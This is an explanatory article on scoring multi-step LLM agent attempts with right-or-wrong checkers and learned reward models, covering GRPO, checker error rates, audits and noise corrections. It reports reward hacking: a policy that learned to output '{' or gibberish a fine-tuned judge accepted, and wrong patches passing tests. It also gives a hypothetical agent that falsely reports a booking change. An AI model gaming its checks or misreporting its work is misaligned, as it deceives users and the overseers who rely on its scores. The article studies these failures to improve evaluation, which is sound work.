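# Scoring LLM agents on multi-step tasks: right-or-wrong checks and learned reward models

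## What it means to score an agent's attempt

A large language model (LLM) produces text, and an LLM agent is an LLM that can also use tools. It can query a database, run a command or write to a customer, then choose its next step based on what comes back. An agent may need hundreds of turns to finish a task, whereas a chatbot answers a question in one. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for the Linux command line whose tasks can run past 300 turns of tool use.

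Scoring an attempt means reducing all of that work to a number. Developers need this score for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can be a 1 or 0 from a program that tests whether the result is correct, or a graded value, such as 0.73, from a second model trained to judge such work.

### Attempts, and what scores them

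An attempt is the full record of an agent's work on one task: its reasoning, its tool calls, what the tools returned, any messages to and from a user, and the final result. Most papers call it a "trajectory" or "rollout". Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) write it as $\tau = (a_1, o_1, \dots, a_T, o_T)$ in *Explorer-Zero*, where $a_t$ is the agent's action at step $t$ and $o_t$ is the observation that comes back. The policy is the language model under training, seen as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. The rule is probabilistic, so sixteen runs of one policy on one task usually produce sixteen different attempts, and these differences make it possible to compare them.

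A checker is a program that marks an attempt 1 (right) or 0 (wrong). It might compare the answer to a maths problem with an answer key, or run the agent's code against a set of tests. Somebody has to write the key or the tests first, and the program can still mark an attempt incorrectly. For example, a checker that compares strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers (Gupta and Joshi, 2026, *Checking the Checkers*).

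A reward model is a model trained to take an attempt as input and return a score. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a test set that measures how well such models judge tool-using agents. It gives each model the tool descriptions, the conversation with the user, and the whole sequence of thoughts, calls and tool outputs. A model that received only the final message could not detect a fluent answer that contradicts what the tools returned. An LLM judge does a similar job, but it is a general-purpose model that a developer prompts to grade the attempt, with no special training.

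An outcome score is a single score for the whole attempt. A step score rates one action within it, and a model that produces step scores is called a process reward model. However, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an "outcome reward model" returns a probability after every token (a word or piece of a word), and the user then averages these probabilities, multiplies them or takes the lowest. Each probability is a forecast of whether the final answer will be correct, not a rating of the step just taken.

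Papers use the word "verifier" for different things. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a verifier is a trained model that outputs the probability that a solution is correct. Yang and colleagues use the word for the program that runs a task's tests. Gupta and Joshi, who survey 58 studies, use it for answer checkers, test runners and judging models. Readers therefore need to know which kind of verifier is meant to interpret a claim such as "verifiers accept wrong answers".

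### What the score is for

Developers use scores to train the policy, to pick the best of several attempts, and to filter training data. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) groups research on learned scores by similar uses.

Training is the most demanding of the three. A raw score is hard to use alone, since 0.6 may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, traces to the DeepSeekMath paper, gets round this by comparing attempts at the same task with one another. The policy makes $G$ attempts, a checker or reward model gives them the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each attempt receives a group-relative advantage:

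$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's rewards spread. The formula subtracts the average from the attempt's reward and divides by the spread. If the result is positive, training makes the actions in that attempt more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. The further the result is from zero, the stronger the effect. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used a group size of 16. Its full training objective also includes one part that limits how much a single update can gain by moving the policy and another that penalises drift from a reference model.

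An attempt's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the others in its group, so adding the same amount to every reward or doubling them all doesn't change the advantage. Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless search in the middle of a successful attempt becomes more likely along with the useful steps. If every attempt in the group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task.

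Some methods don't use groups. Yang and colleagues run one attempt per task and train a second network to predict the reward, then use that prediction in place of the group's average reward.

Picking the best attempt needs no further training of the policy. Cobbe and colleagues generated 100 solutions to each maths problem, scored them all, and returned the one with the highest score. Results improved with up to about 400 candidates, then got worse. They attributed the decline to the growing risk of finding a wrong solution that the scoring model rates too highly. A learned score is especially useful for picking attempts because a user's question rarely comes with an answer key.

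In filtering, developers keep the old attempts that scored well and train a model to imitate them. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with records of real programming work, and uses the same reward model, called a "critic", to choose among finished attempts.

A reward model can be good enough for one of these uses and unfit for another, because they depend on different properties of the score. Picking a winner depends only on which attempt scores highest. GRPO also depends on the relative gaps between scores. A filter that keeps every attempt scoring above 0.8 depends on the absolute score, and therefore on calibration, which is how closely a score, read as a probability, matches how often attempts with that score are right.

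### Four attempts at moving a booking

A convenient example is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test for customer-service agents. Its airline part has a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, thirteen tools for reading and changing the database, and a document of rules on matters such as baggage and cancellations. (The paper calls this document a "policy", which is unrelated to the policy in training.) A second language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state.

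Suppose that a customer wants to move a booking to a later flight. The agent must keep within the fare rules and report the fee. Four attempts at the task might go like this:

| Attempt | What the agent does | Check of the final database |
|---|---|---|
| A | Checks the fare rules, finds a permitted flight, takes the payment, moves the booking and reports the correct fee | 1 |
| B | Moves the booking to the same flight and reports the correct fee, but never checks the fare rules; the change happens to be allowed | 1 |
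| C | Checks the fare rules and finds the right flight, but the payment call fails and the booking stays where it was | 0 |
| D | Does nothing, and tells the customer that the booking has moved | 0 |

Every mark in the last column is correct about the database, but B earned its 1 by luck, and the same habit would break the rules on a stricter ticket. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a 1 under their own reward may be necessary for success without being sufficient, since an agent could, for instance, process a return that the customer never explicitly confirmed. Their full reward multiplies the database mark by a second mark, which is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, such as the fee, and 0 otherwise. This would not change any of the four scores here, because A and B both report the fee and C and D already have 0.

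C and D differ more than A and B do, because C failed at the payment while D deceived the customer. A person who read all four records would put A first and D last, but might hesitate over whether B's lucky success is worth more than C's careful failure. A reward model automates that reading, so whoever writes its grading rules has to settle such questions. Wang and colleagues, in their rules for the planning tasks of Plan-RewardBench, give the lowest possible mark to any attempt that claims to have used a tool without calling it, as D does.

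Still, the database check is fast and repeatable, and it doesn't restrict how the agent words the conversation. It also remains in use. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in ten domains, in which agents build a small on-screen form for the user instead of chatting. An attempt succeeds only if the final database exactly matches the correct one.

### From learned preferences to programs, and the trouble with long tasks

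Learned scores became standard for language models before program-based checks did. In the method that OpenAI's InstructGPT popularised in 2022, people compared pairs of answers, developers trained a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, and reinforcement learning trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored higher. Cobbe and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had already tried a learned score on problems with a right answer. They collected 8,500 grade-school maths problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled every solution by its final answer alone, and trained a model on the labels. Using that model to choose solutions helped about as much as making the solver thirty times larger. They also noticed that some solutions reached the right number by bad reasoning and were still labelled correct.

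*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the alternative. It kept the training objective of the preference recipe but replaced the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. The training set was about 30,000 prompts, either maths problems or instructions that a program could check. For school maths, adding a reward model's scores to the check gave worse results than the check alone. *DeepSeek-R1* made the approach famous a few months later. Its developers used rule-based rewards for maths, code and logic. They avoided neural reward models for these tasks because retraining them takes a lot of computation and because they had seen reward hacking (a policy raising its score without doing the task as intended) with such models in large training runs. With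 rule-based rewards only, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developers still used reward models for general requests, where no rule could determine whether an answer was good, but they limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

All of this concerned problems that a model solves in one sitting. Long agent tasks reopened the question, because a pass/fail check still returns a single bit however much work went into the attempt. Yang and colleagues report that one batch of attempts takes hundreds of sandbox-hours, a sandbox being the isolated computer in which an agent works. Their first training campaign on pass/fail rewards never did better than the model it started from, so they switched to counting how many of a task's separate tests the agent had passed. The single bit may not explain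 the whole failure, since the later, successful campaign also used different tasks and a better-prepared reward predictor. But the arithmetic of GRPO also suggests that pass/fail rewards are a problem. Liu and colleagues work out that if a policy solves a task with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts will all earn the same pass/fail reward with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a task that the policy solves once in a hundred tries, and a group of 16, that probability is about 85%. In those cases the policy learns nothing from sixteen long attempts, even if half of them were like C and half like D.

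Outside benchmarks, there may be no check to run. In the programming records that Wang and colleagues collected, the best available sign of success was how much of the agent's code survived into the final version, and they could determine this for only 4% of about 152,000 pieces of work. The obvious remedy is a reward model that can tell C from D, but reward models are also less accurate on long attempts. When Wang and colleagues tested two types of purpose-built reward model and general LLM judges on Plan-RewardBench, the accuracy of all of them fell sharply on the longest attempts.

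## Marking an attempt right or wrong, and measuring the marker's errors

Checkers don't lose accuracy on long attempts as reward models do, because a program that compares two databases works as well after 300 steps as after three. But checkers make other mistakes, and a policy trained on a checker's marks is also trained on those mistakes.

### Four ways to produce the mark

Many checkers compare the agent's final answer with a reference. Someone must supply the reference, the agent must put its answer where the checker can find it, and the checker needs rules for deciding when two expressions are equal. Such checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, since nobody can write rules for every way of stating a right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejected 0.028672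 because the reference was the equal fraction 448/15625. The reference can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report annotation errors in 62% of a sample of Text2SQL problems, which ask a model to turn a question into a database query.

For code, the checker usually runs the agent's result against tests. According to *Dockerless* (2026), each software project needs a container image (a packaged copy of the system the code runs on) with the right library versions, a curated set of tests, and a working program to run them. Building all this takes a lot of work, and many real projects have no usable tests. Tests err mostly by accepting wrong code, because they try only some of the possible inputs. Gupta and Joshi report that measured success on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell by up to 19.3–28.9% when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold.

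A badly assembled test setup makes the opposite error, marking correct work wrong. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) took 50 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports, and ran the known correct patch (a set of code changes) for each through its own setup. The setup rejected 23 of the 50 patches, nine of them because it used the wrong program to run the tests for two of the projects.

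A third kind of checker compares the final state of the environment with the required one, as τ-bench does with its airline database. This requires an environment that can be reset to the same starting point for every attempt, and a correct final state for each task. The checker accepts attempts that reach the right state by a forbidden route, such as the unconfirmed return that Yao and colleagues describe. It can also reject good work if a task has several acceptable endings. If a customer asks for "a later flight" and two qualify, a checker that stores only one as the answer will reject the other.

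The fourth way is to give an LLM judge the agent's answer and the reference answer and ask whether they match. This requires a prompt and enough computing power to run the judge on every attempt. A judge can recognise that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same, but it tends to accept too many wrong answers. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, the right answer was −50, the model's response ended in a string of empty answer boxes, and the judge accepted it. However, Gupta and Joshi mention a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that was too strict, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of right ones.

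### The two error rates and the signal that remains

Let $r$ be an attempt's true reward, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\tilde r$ be the checker's mark. The false-positive rate $p$ is the share of wrong attempts that the checker accepts, and the false-negative rate $n$ is the share of right attempts that it rejects:

$$p = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r = 0), \qquad n = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r = 1)$$

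This $p$ is not the chance of solving a task, which the previous section also called $p$. "Right" means whatever the developer intends to reward. If the developer wants the agent to check the fare rules as well as move the booking, attempt B's score of 1 in the booking example was a false positive.

A wrong attempt gets a 1 with probability $p$, so its expected mark is $p$. A right attempt gets a 1 with probability $1-n$, so that is its expected mark. One formula covers both cases:

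$$E[\tilde r \mid r] = p + (1 - p - n)\,r$$

Cai and colleagues prove this on the assumption that the errors depend only on whether the attempt is right, and not on its wording or on the task. GRPO subtracts the group's average mark from each attempt's mark, and the constant $p$ disappears. What remains is the true reward multiplied by

$$J = 1 - p - n,$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. It is the gap between how often right attempts get a 1 and how often wrong attempts do. A perfect checker has $J = 1$. At $J = 0$ the marks carry no information, and below zero they favour wrong attempts.

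Cai and colleagues counted errors on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, using answers from the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A rule-based checker rejected 52 right answers (10.4% of the 500 problems) and accepted no wrong ones. An LLM judge rejected 81 right answers (16.2%) and accepted 168 wrong ones (33.6%). If we use these shares as $n$ and $p$, the checker has $J = 1 - 0 - 0.104 = 0.896$ and the judge has $J = 1 - 0.336 - 0.162 = 0.502$, so training on the judge's marks would keep about half of the signal.

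However, $p$ should be calculated over only the wrong answers, and $n$ over only the right ones. If 250 of the 500 answers were right, the judge would have $p = 168/250 = 0.672$, $n = 81/250 = 0.324$ and $J = 0.004$. The highest $J$ that fits the judge's counts is about 0.035, with 205 right answers. So the judge's marks on this sample carried almost no information, although the 0.502 looks tolerable. The rule-based checker, with 250 right answers, would have $n = 0.208$ and $J = 0.792$.

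Other published figures are easy to misread in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% of which were right. That percentage is a share of the rejected answers, and $n$ could be much lower if the checker accepted most of the right answers.

### Audits of answer checkers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested rule-based checkers and judging models on 8,000 answers to maths problems, two for each of 1,000 problems from each of four training sets. GPT-4o labelled every answer by comparing it with the reference answer. To test these labels, two people independently judged 1,000 examples, some from a fifth set on general science. Their judgements agreed closely with GPT-4o's, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.93.

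Three popular rule-based checkers had a precision above 99%, meaning that over 99% of the answers they accepted were right. Their recall, the share of right answers they accepted ($1-n$), averaged 86% and fell to 78% on Skywork-OR1, one of the harder sets. On general science, one checker's recall was only 47%. Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the complex problems that only those models solve. This is a problem for training because $n$ can rise as the policy improves.

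They then used language models to recheck the rejected answers. On these difficult cases, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with no special training, had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.59. The best model trained for the task reached 0.90 and 0.86. A hybrid, which uses a model only on answers the rule-based checker has rejected, raised overall recall by about three points and kept precision above 98%.

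The hybrid also helped in training. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and averaged its scores on six maths benchmarks. The model scored 55.0 when trained with the rule-based checker alone and 57.3 with a hybrid that added an untuned 1.5-billion-parameter judge, which took 25.7% more training time. Fine-tuning the judge on labelled answers made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers but a worse source of reward. Its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, yet the policy trained with it peaked at only 55.6. After about 450 training steps the policy's reward rose sharply, and GPT-4o's marks for the same policy later fell sharply. The policy had started to answer with a single "{" or a long run of gibberish, and the fine-tuned judge accepted these answers.

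Huang and colleagues tested how common this weakness was by building 13 kinds of nonsense answer for 471 problems. Judges that write out their reasoning before the verdict accepted up to 77.9% of one kind. xVerify-3B, which outputs the verdict directly, accepted about 1% or fewer of the main kinds, and its rewards during training stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. The untuned judge from the successful hybrid accepted over 20% of several kinds, but the policy never exploited this, perhaps because the policy was too weak to find the trick. Huang and colleagues recommend rule-based checkers where their precision and recall are both high, hybrids elsewhere, and judges that output the verdict directly.

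Their audit shows how many right answers the checkers rejected, but not which forms of answer they tend to reject. Xin (2026) measured this in *Where the Verifier Fails* by rewriting reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. Any rejection is then certain to be a false negative, so no person or stronger model has to label it. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewriting to 4,990 reference answers and obtained 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations. Xin also made changes that do alter the meaning, to catch false positives.

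The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers. Two configurations of the same library, Math-Verify, differed only in how they extracted the answer, yet they disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in that library's default configuration, and a developer could fix most of these in an afternoon.

One checker accepted 87.3% of the equivalent answers and wrongly rejected none. It crashed on or failed to parse the other 12.7%, so Xin recommends reporting such failures separately from rejections. The same checker tolerated a difference of one part in 10,000, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more and rejected every such answer when the reference was smaller. An average error rate would hide this dependence on the reference's size.

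Xin's percentages show where a checker is likely to fail. They aren't estimates of $n$ for any particular agent, because a model doesn't write all 43 forms equally often.

### Audits of tests

Gupta and Joshi also describe an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of SWE-bench. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an attacker that kept revising its work found a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests. A single try was enough for 18.4% of the tasks. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that wrong patches passed the tests on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Pro V2, a newer benchmark.

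These figures are the share of tasks on which a deliberate search succeeded. They can't serve as $p$ for an agent trying to fix the bug, because $p$ is the share of wrong attempts that pass. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) is more relevant because it examined attempts that a policy made during training. Judged by stricter tests, weak tests wrongly rewarded 8.82% of the attempts, but the stricter tests also had errors, and only about half of those attempts contained code that was actually wrong.

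Adding tests to reduce false positives can make marking worse by creating false negatives. Gupta and Joshi report that when language models wrote extra tests for this purpose, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference patch.

### How random errors affect training

An error is random if it depends only on whether the attempt is right. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives what GRPO should do under such errors. If $b$ is the probability that the policy produces a wrong attempt, then $b$ changes during training at the rate

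$$\dot b = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the marks in a group. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction. If $J$ is positive, wrong attempts become rarer, though more slowly than with a perfect checker. If $J$ is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, wrong attempts take over.

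Some experiments fit this well. Gupta and Joshi report runs by Lv in which the marks for 40% of the questions were reversed, so that right answers to those questions got 0 and wrong ones got 1. This makes $p = n = 0.4$ and $J = 0.2$. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when no marks were reversed. When the marks for half of the questions were reversed, making $J$ zero, the model learned nothing.

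Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when only 30% of the questions had reversed marks, although $J$ was 0.4, for which the equation predicts slow learning rather than collapse. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) offers the partial explanation that a model tolerates bad rewards better on tasks that already suit it. In its experiments, Qwen2.5-7B still performed reasonably well in maths even with random rewards. Prior exposure to the test problems may also play a part. Given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.60% of the problems, against 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B, so it had probably seen many of them before. A Qwen model's tolerance of noisy rewards on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence that another model would tolerate them on a new task.

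The harm done by marking errors also depends on the training setup. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by El Mansouri in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Restoring a standard limit on the size of updates recovered about 6 points in a short test. The arrangement of the errors also made a difference. In runs by Plesner, reversing every mark in up to 15% of the groups of attempts lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing the marks of 10% of individual attempts lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7.

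False positives do more harm than false negatives, even when $J$ is the same. Gupta and Joshi report that in *Rate or Fate?*'s experiments on Python programming tasks, error-free marks led to a score of 20.8. With $J = 0.3$, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

A possible reason is that the equation divides $J$ by $\sigma$. Take a policy that is right 20% of the time. A checker with $p = 0.1$ and $n = 0.6$ gives a 1 to 16% of its attempts, so $\sigma$ is 0.37 and $J/\sigma$ is 0.82. A checker with $p = 0.6$ and $n = 0.1$ gives a 1 to 66%, so $\sigma$ is 0.47 and $J/\sigma$ is 0.63. The second checker's signal is 23% weaker, although $J$ is 0.3 for both. The order reverses for a policy that is right 80% of the time, so this argument applies to hard tasks. On hard tasks, false positives also do damage in groups where every attempt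 is wrong. Without them, all the marks would be 0 and the policy would stay the same, but false positives can make training reinforce whichever wrong attempts happened to get a 1.

The effects of errors that follow a pattern are harder to predict from $J$. The weak tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* raised the training reward without changing accuracy on separate problems, and wrongly rewarded attempts did not become more common. By contrast, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong references rose, with measurable losses at 20–30%. When all the references were wrong, the model scored 8.6 points lower on MATH-500 and 11.4 points lower on the AIME competition than with clean data. The worst case, a false positive that the policy learns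 to trigger at will, needs separate treatment.

Almost all of this evidence comes from single answers in maths and code. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi found no study that measures how checker errors affect the training of long-running agents.

### Correcting the update

If a developer knows a checker's error rates, can training compensate for them? An obvious idea is to solve the formula for the true reward:

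$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - p}{1 - p - n}$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $n = 0.2$, a mark of 1 becomes 1.29 and a mark of 0 becomes −0.14, and the average over many right attempts is exactly 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) presented an unbiased reward of this sort before anyone trained language models this way. Cai and colleagues call their version the backward correction. The correction requires both error rates, and because it divides by $J$, it becomes unstable when $J$ is small.

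Their forward correction needs only $n$. It gives an attempt the weight $n$ if the checker accepted it and $n - 1$ if the checker rejected it. With $n = 0.2$, a right attempt gets 0.2 four times out of five and −0.8 otherwise, which averages to zero. A wrong attempt averages $p \cdot n + (1-p)(n-1) = -(1-p-n) = -J$. So on average, the updates from right attempts cancel out, and the updates from wrong attempts make wrong attempts less likely. Since the policy's probabilities must add up to 1, right attempts become more likely by the same total amount.

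To estimate $n$ during training, Cai and colleagues send a random 10% of the rejected attempts to a small judge called TinyV. Suppose the checker accepts 600 of 1,000 attempts and rejects 400. TinyV checks about 40 of the 400 and marks 10 of them right. That implies about 100 false negatives among all 400, so $n$ is $100/(100+600)$, or about 0.14. The calculation assumes that all 600 accepted attempts are right, so it suits rule-based checkers with very few false positives.

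They compared this method with three other rewards on four models. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over six maths benchmarks. "Appeals" means that TinyV's reversals change the reward but the update has no correction.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | LLM judge | Appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
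| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than the rule-based checker. Appeals alone did worse than the checker on three of the four models, possibly because TinyV accepted some wrong answers. Training on the judge's marks did worse than training on the checker's on all four models, and it left Llama scoring lower than before training.

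In a harsher test, Cai and colleagues set $p$ to 0.2 and made $n$ either 0.05 or 0.45 depending on the answer's format, which breaks the assumption behind their formulas. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3 to 17.6, while training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9. With simpler injected errors, uncorrected training also damaged Llama's general knowledge, lowering its accuracy on a set of science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%. With the forward correction, its accuracy was 74.2%.

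It is less clear why the correction works. The forward weight is the mark minus a constant, $1 - n$, and subtracting the same constant from every mark doesn't change the average direction of an update. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the constant matters in practice because real training uses small batches and limits the size of each update. GRPO's usual step of subtracting the group's average and dividing by the spread would cancel the correction, so they omit that step, and some of the gain may come from omitting it. The results barely changed when they set $n$ to wrong values between 0.1 and 0.3 instead of the true 0.2, which is consistent with the exact constant mattering little.

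Gupta and Joshi report that in the experiments in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the correction didn't help when the wrong references came from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. Such errors depend on the question and on which wrong answers the model tends to give, so a single value of $n$ can't describe them. Rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes no tests of the correction against false positives that a policy can trigger.

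### Measuring a checker on the agent's own attempts

A developer can't take $p$ and $n$ from someone else's audit, because both depend on the checker's configuration and the agent's output. The following procedure combines the methods above.

1. Write down what counts as right. For the booking task, this means deciding whether attempt B deserves its 1.

2. Run known results through the checker before any training. A correct solution to each task should get 1, and an attempt that does nothing should get 0. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* caught its 23 failures with the first half of this test, then removed or replaced tasks until all 55 in its final set passed.

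3. Collect attempts from the current policy, and favour many tasks over many attempts per task. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight attempts at the same problem. At that level, eight attempts tell a developer about as much as 1.7 independent ones.

4. Draw random samples of both accepted and rejected attempts, and have people or a more thorough check judge them without seeing the checker's mark. Count crashes and timeouts separately.

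5. Scale the samples up. Suppose that the checker accepted 3,000 of 10,000 attempts and that reviewers read 200 from each side. They find 20 wrong attempts among the accepted ones, which implies 300 false positives and 2,700 right attempts. They find 10 right attempts among the rejected ones, which implies 350 false negatives and 6,650 wrong attempts. Then $p = 300/6{,}950 = 0.043$, $n = 350/3{,}050 = 0.115$ and $J = 0.84$. Ten cases are few, though. Allowing for chance in that sample alone, $n$ could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.19.

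6. Break the errors down by task, difficulty and form of answer. A judge that worked without a reference, in a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest. A single $n$ would have hidden this.

7. Repeat the measurement during training, on fresh attempts. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark attempts at 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint and compared the result with the training reward. That is how they found that their fine-tuned judge had failed at about step 450, when the reward alone suggested that training was going better than ever.

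## Training a model to score a whole attempt

A reward model can score attempts at tasks that have no checker. But a developer needs graded attempts to train one, and those grades often come from a checker. The developer decides what the model will read, collects and labels attempts, chooses the form of the model's output, and trains the model on the labeled attempts.

### What the model reads

The input always includes the task. The developer decides whether to add the agent's reasoning, its actions, the tool outputs and the final answer. The tool outputs matter for attempts like C in the booking example, where the failed payment first appears in one of them.

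In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured how much each part of a reward model's input contributes. They trained a reward model on web shopping and on text simulations of household chores and science experiments. They used it to pick the best of five attempts at each task, across nine kinds of task that included text games and tool use. When the input included the reasoning, the actions and every tool output except the last, the chosen attempts averaged 61.5 out of 100. The average was 61.2 without the tool outputs, 61.1 without the reasoning, and 58.3 with the actions alone.

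Xia and colleagues conclude that the actions carry most of the information, and that reading only the actions saves computation with little loss in performance. Although the average loss was small, using the actions alone lowered the score on a maze task from 80 to 44, and on a set of text adventure games from 30.0 to 22.1. Scores on the nine tasks also depend mostly on what the agent does, so the results are weak evidence that the actions are enough to judge attempts like D, whose main fault is a false report.

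### A worked recipe

In *MAPORL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to solve problems by discussing them. They scored each answer with a reward model, which they call a verifier. The verifier reads written solutions rather than records of tool use, but the same method works for any attempt with a right-or-wrong label.

Park and colleagues started with 7,463 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that Cobbe and colleagues collected. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, generated 100 solutions to each question, about 746,000 in total. Park and colleagues discarded solutions that didn't give the answer in the required format, and labelled the rest 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

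Next, they randomly chose 20 right and 20 wrong solutions for each question. If a question had too few right solutions, they showed the model a correct example and asked for more. If it had too few wrong ones, they asked the model for solutions with a trivial error. This left about 299,000 solutions. They did the same for ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell what follows from a passage of text. For ANLI, they used 10,000 questions with 50 solutions each, and kept 10 right and 10 wrong solutions per question.

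Without balancing, the verifier could predict the label from the question alone, because almost all solutions to an easy question are right. With 20 right and 20 wrong solutions to each question, the question doesn't help predict the label. The deliberately introduced errors are a weakness, though, because they may be easier to spot than the mistakes a model makes naturally.

The verifier is a compressed copy of Phi-3-mini with a linear head, an extra layer that turns the model's internal state into a score. A softmax function keeps the score between 0 and 1. Park and colleagues trained it with QLoRA, a method that saves memory by training a small set of added weights and leaving the compressed model unchanged.

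Let $V_\theta(q, s^{1:x})$ be the verifier's score after it has read question $q$ and the first $x$ tokens of solution $s$, and let $y$ be the solution's label. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, added up over every question $i$, solution $j$ and token position $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i,j,x}\Big[\,y_{ij}\log V_\theta(q_i, s_{ij}^{1:x}) + (1-y_{ij})\log\big(1 - V_\theta(q_i, s_{ij}^{1:x})\big)\Big]$$

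If a solution is correct, only the first term counts. A score of 0.9 then adds 0.11 to the loss, while a score of 0.1 adds 2.30. The formula printed in the paper is missing the minus sign, so minimising it as printed would train the verifier to give correct solutions low scores.

Park and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as "right". At that threshold, the verifier's accuracy was 0.91 on GSM8K and 0.92 on ANLI. If half of the GSM8K test solutions were right, as in the training data, the false-positive and false-negative rates add up to 0.18, so $J$ is 0.82. They also trained the verifier and the policy on separate problems to keep the policy from overfitting to the verifier.

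### Why yes-or-no labels produce a graded score

Every training label in this recipe is 0 or 1, but the verifier can return a score in between, such as 0.7. Park and colleagues prove that the ideal verifier's score is the probability that the final answer will be right.

Take one question and one opening of a solution, and let $\eta$ be the share of solutions with this opening that end in a right answer. If the verifier gives the opening a score of $v$, the average loss and its derivative are

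$$\ell(v) = -\eta\log v - (1-\eta)\log(1-v), \qquad \ell'(v) = \frac{v-\eta}{v(1-v)}.$$

The derivative is negative when $v$ is below $\eta$ and positive when $v$ is above it, so the loss is lowest at $v = \eta$. For example, if 7 in 10 solutions with the same opening end up right, a score of 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a score of 0.5 and 0.76 for a score of 0.9. The squared error $(v-y)^2$ is also lowest on average at $v = \eta$, so a developer can use either loss.

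The proof assumes that the model is flexible enough to give every opening its own ideal score. It also implies that the ideal score for a finished solution is exactly 1 or 0, because the answer is either right or wrong. If a real verifier gives a finished attempt 0.73, that score reflects the verifier's uncertainty rather than partial credit. An ideal reward model trained on the database check would therefore give C and D the same score of 0.

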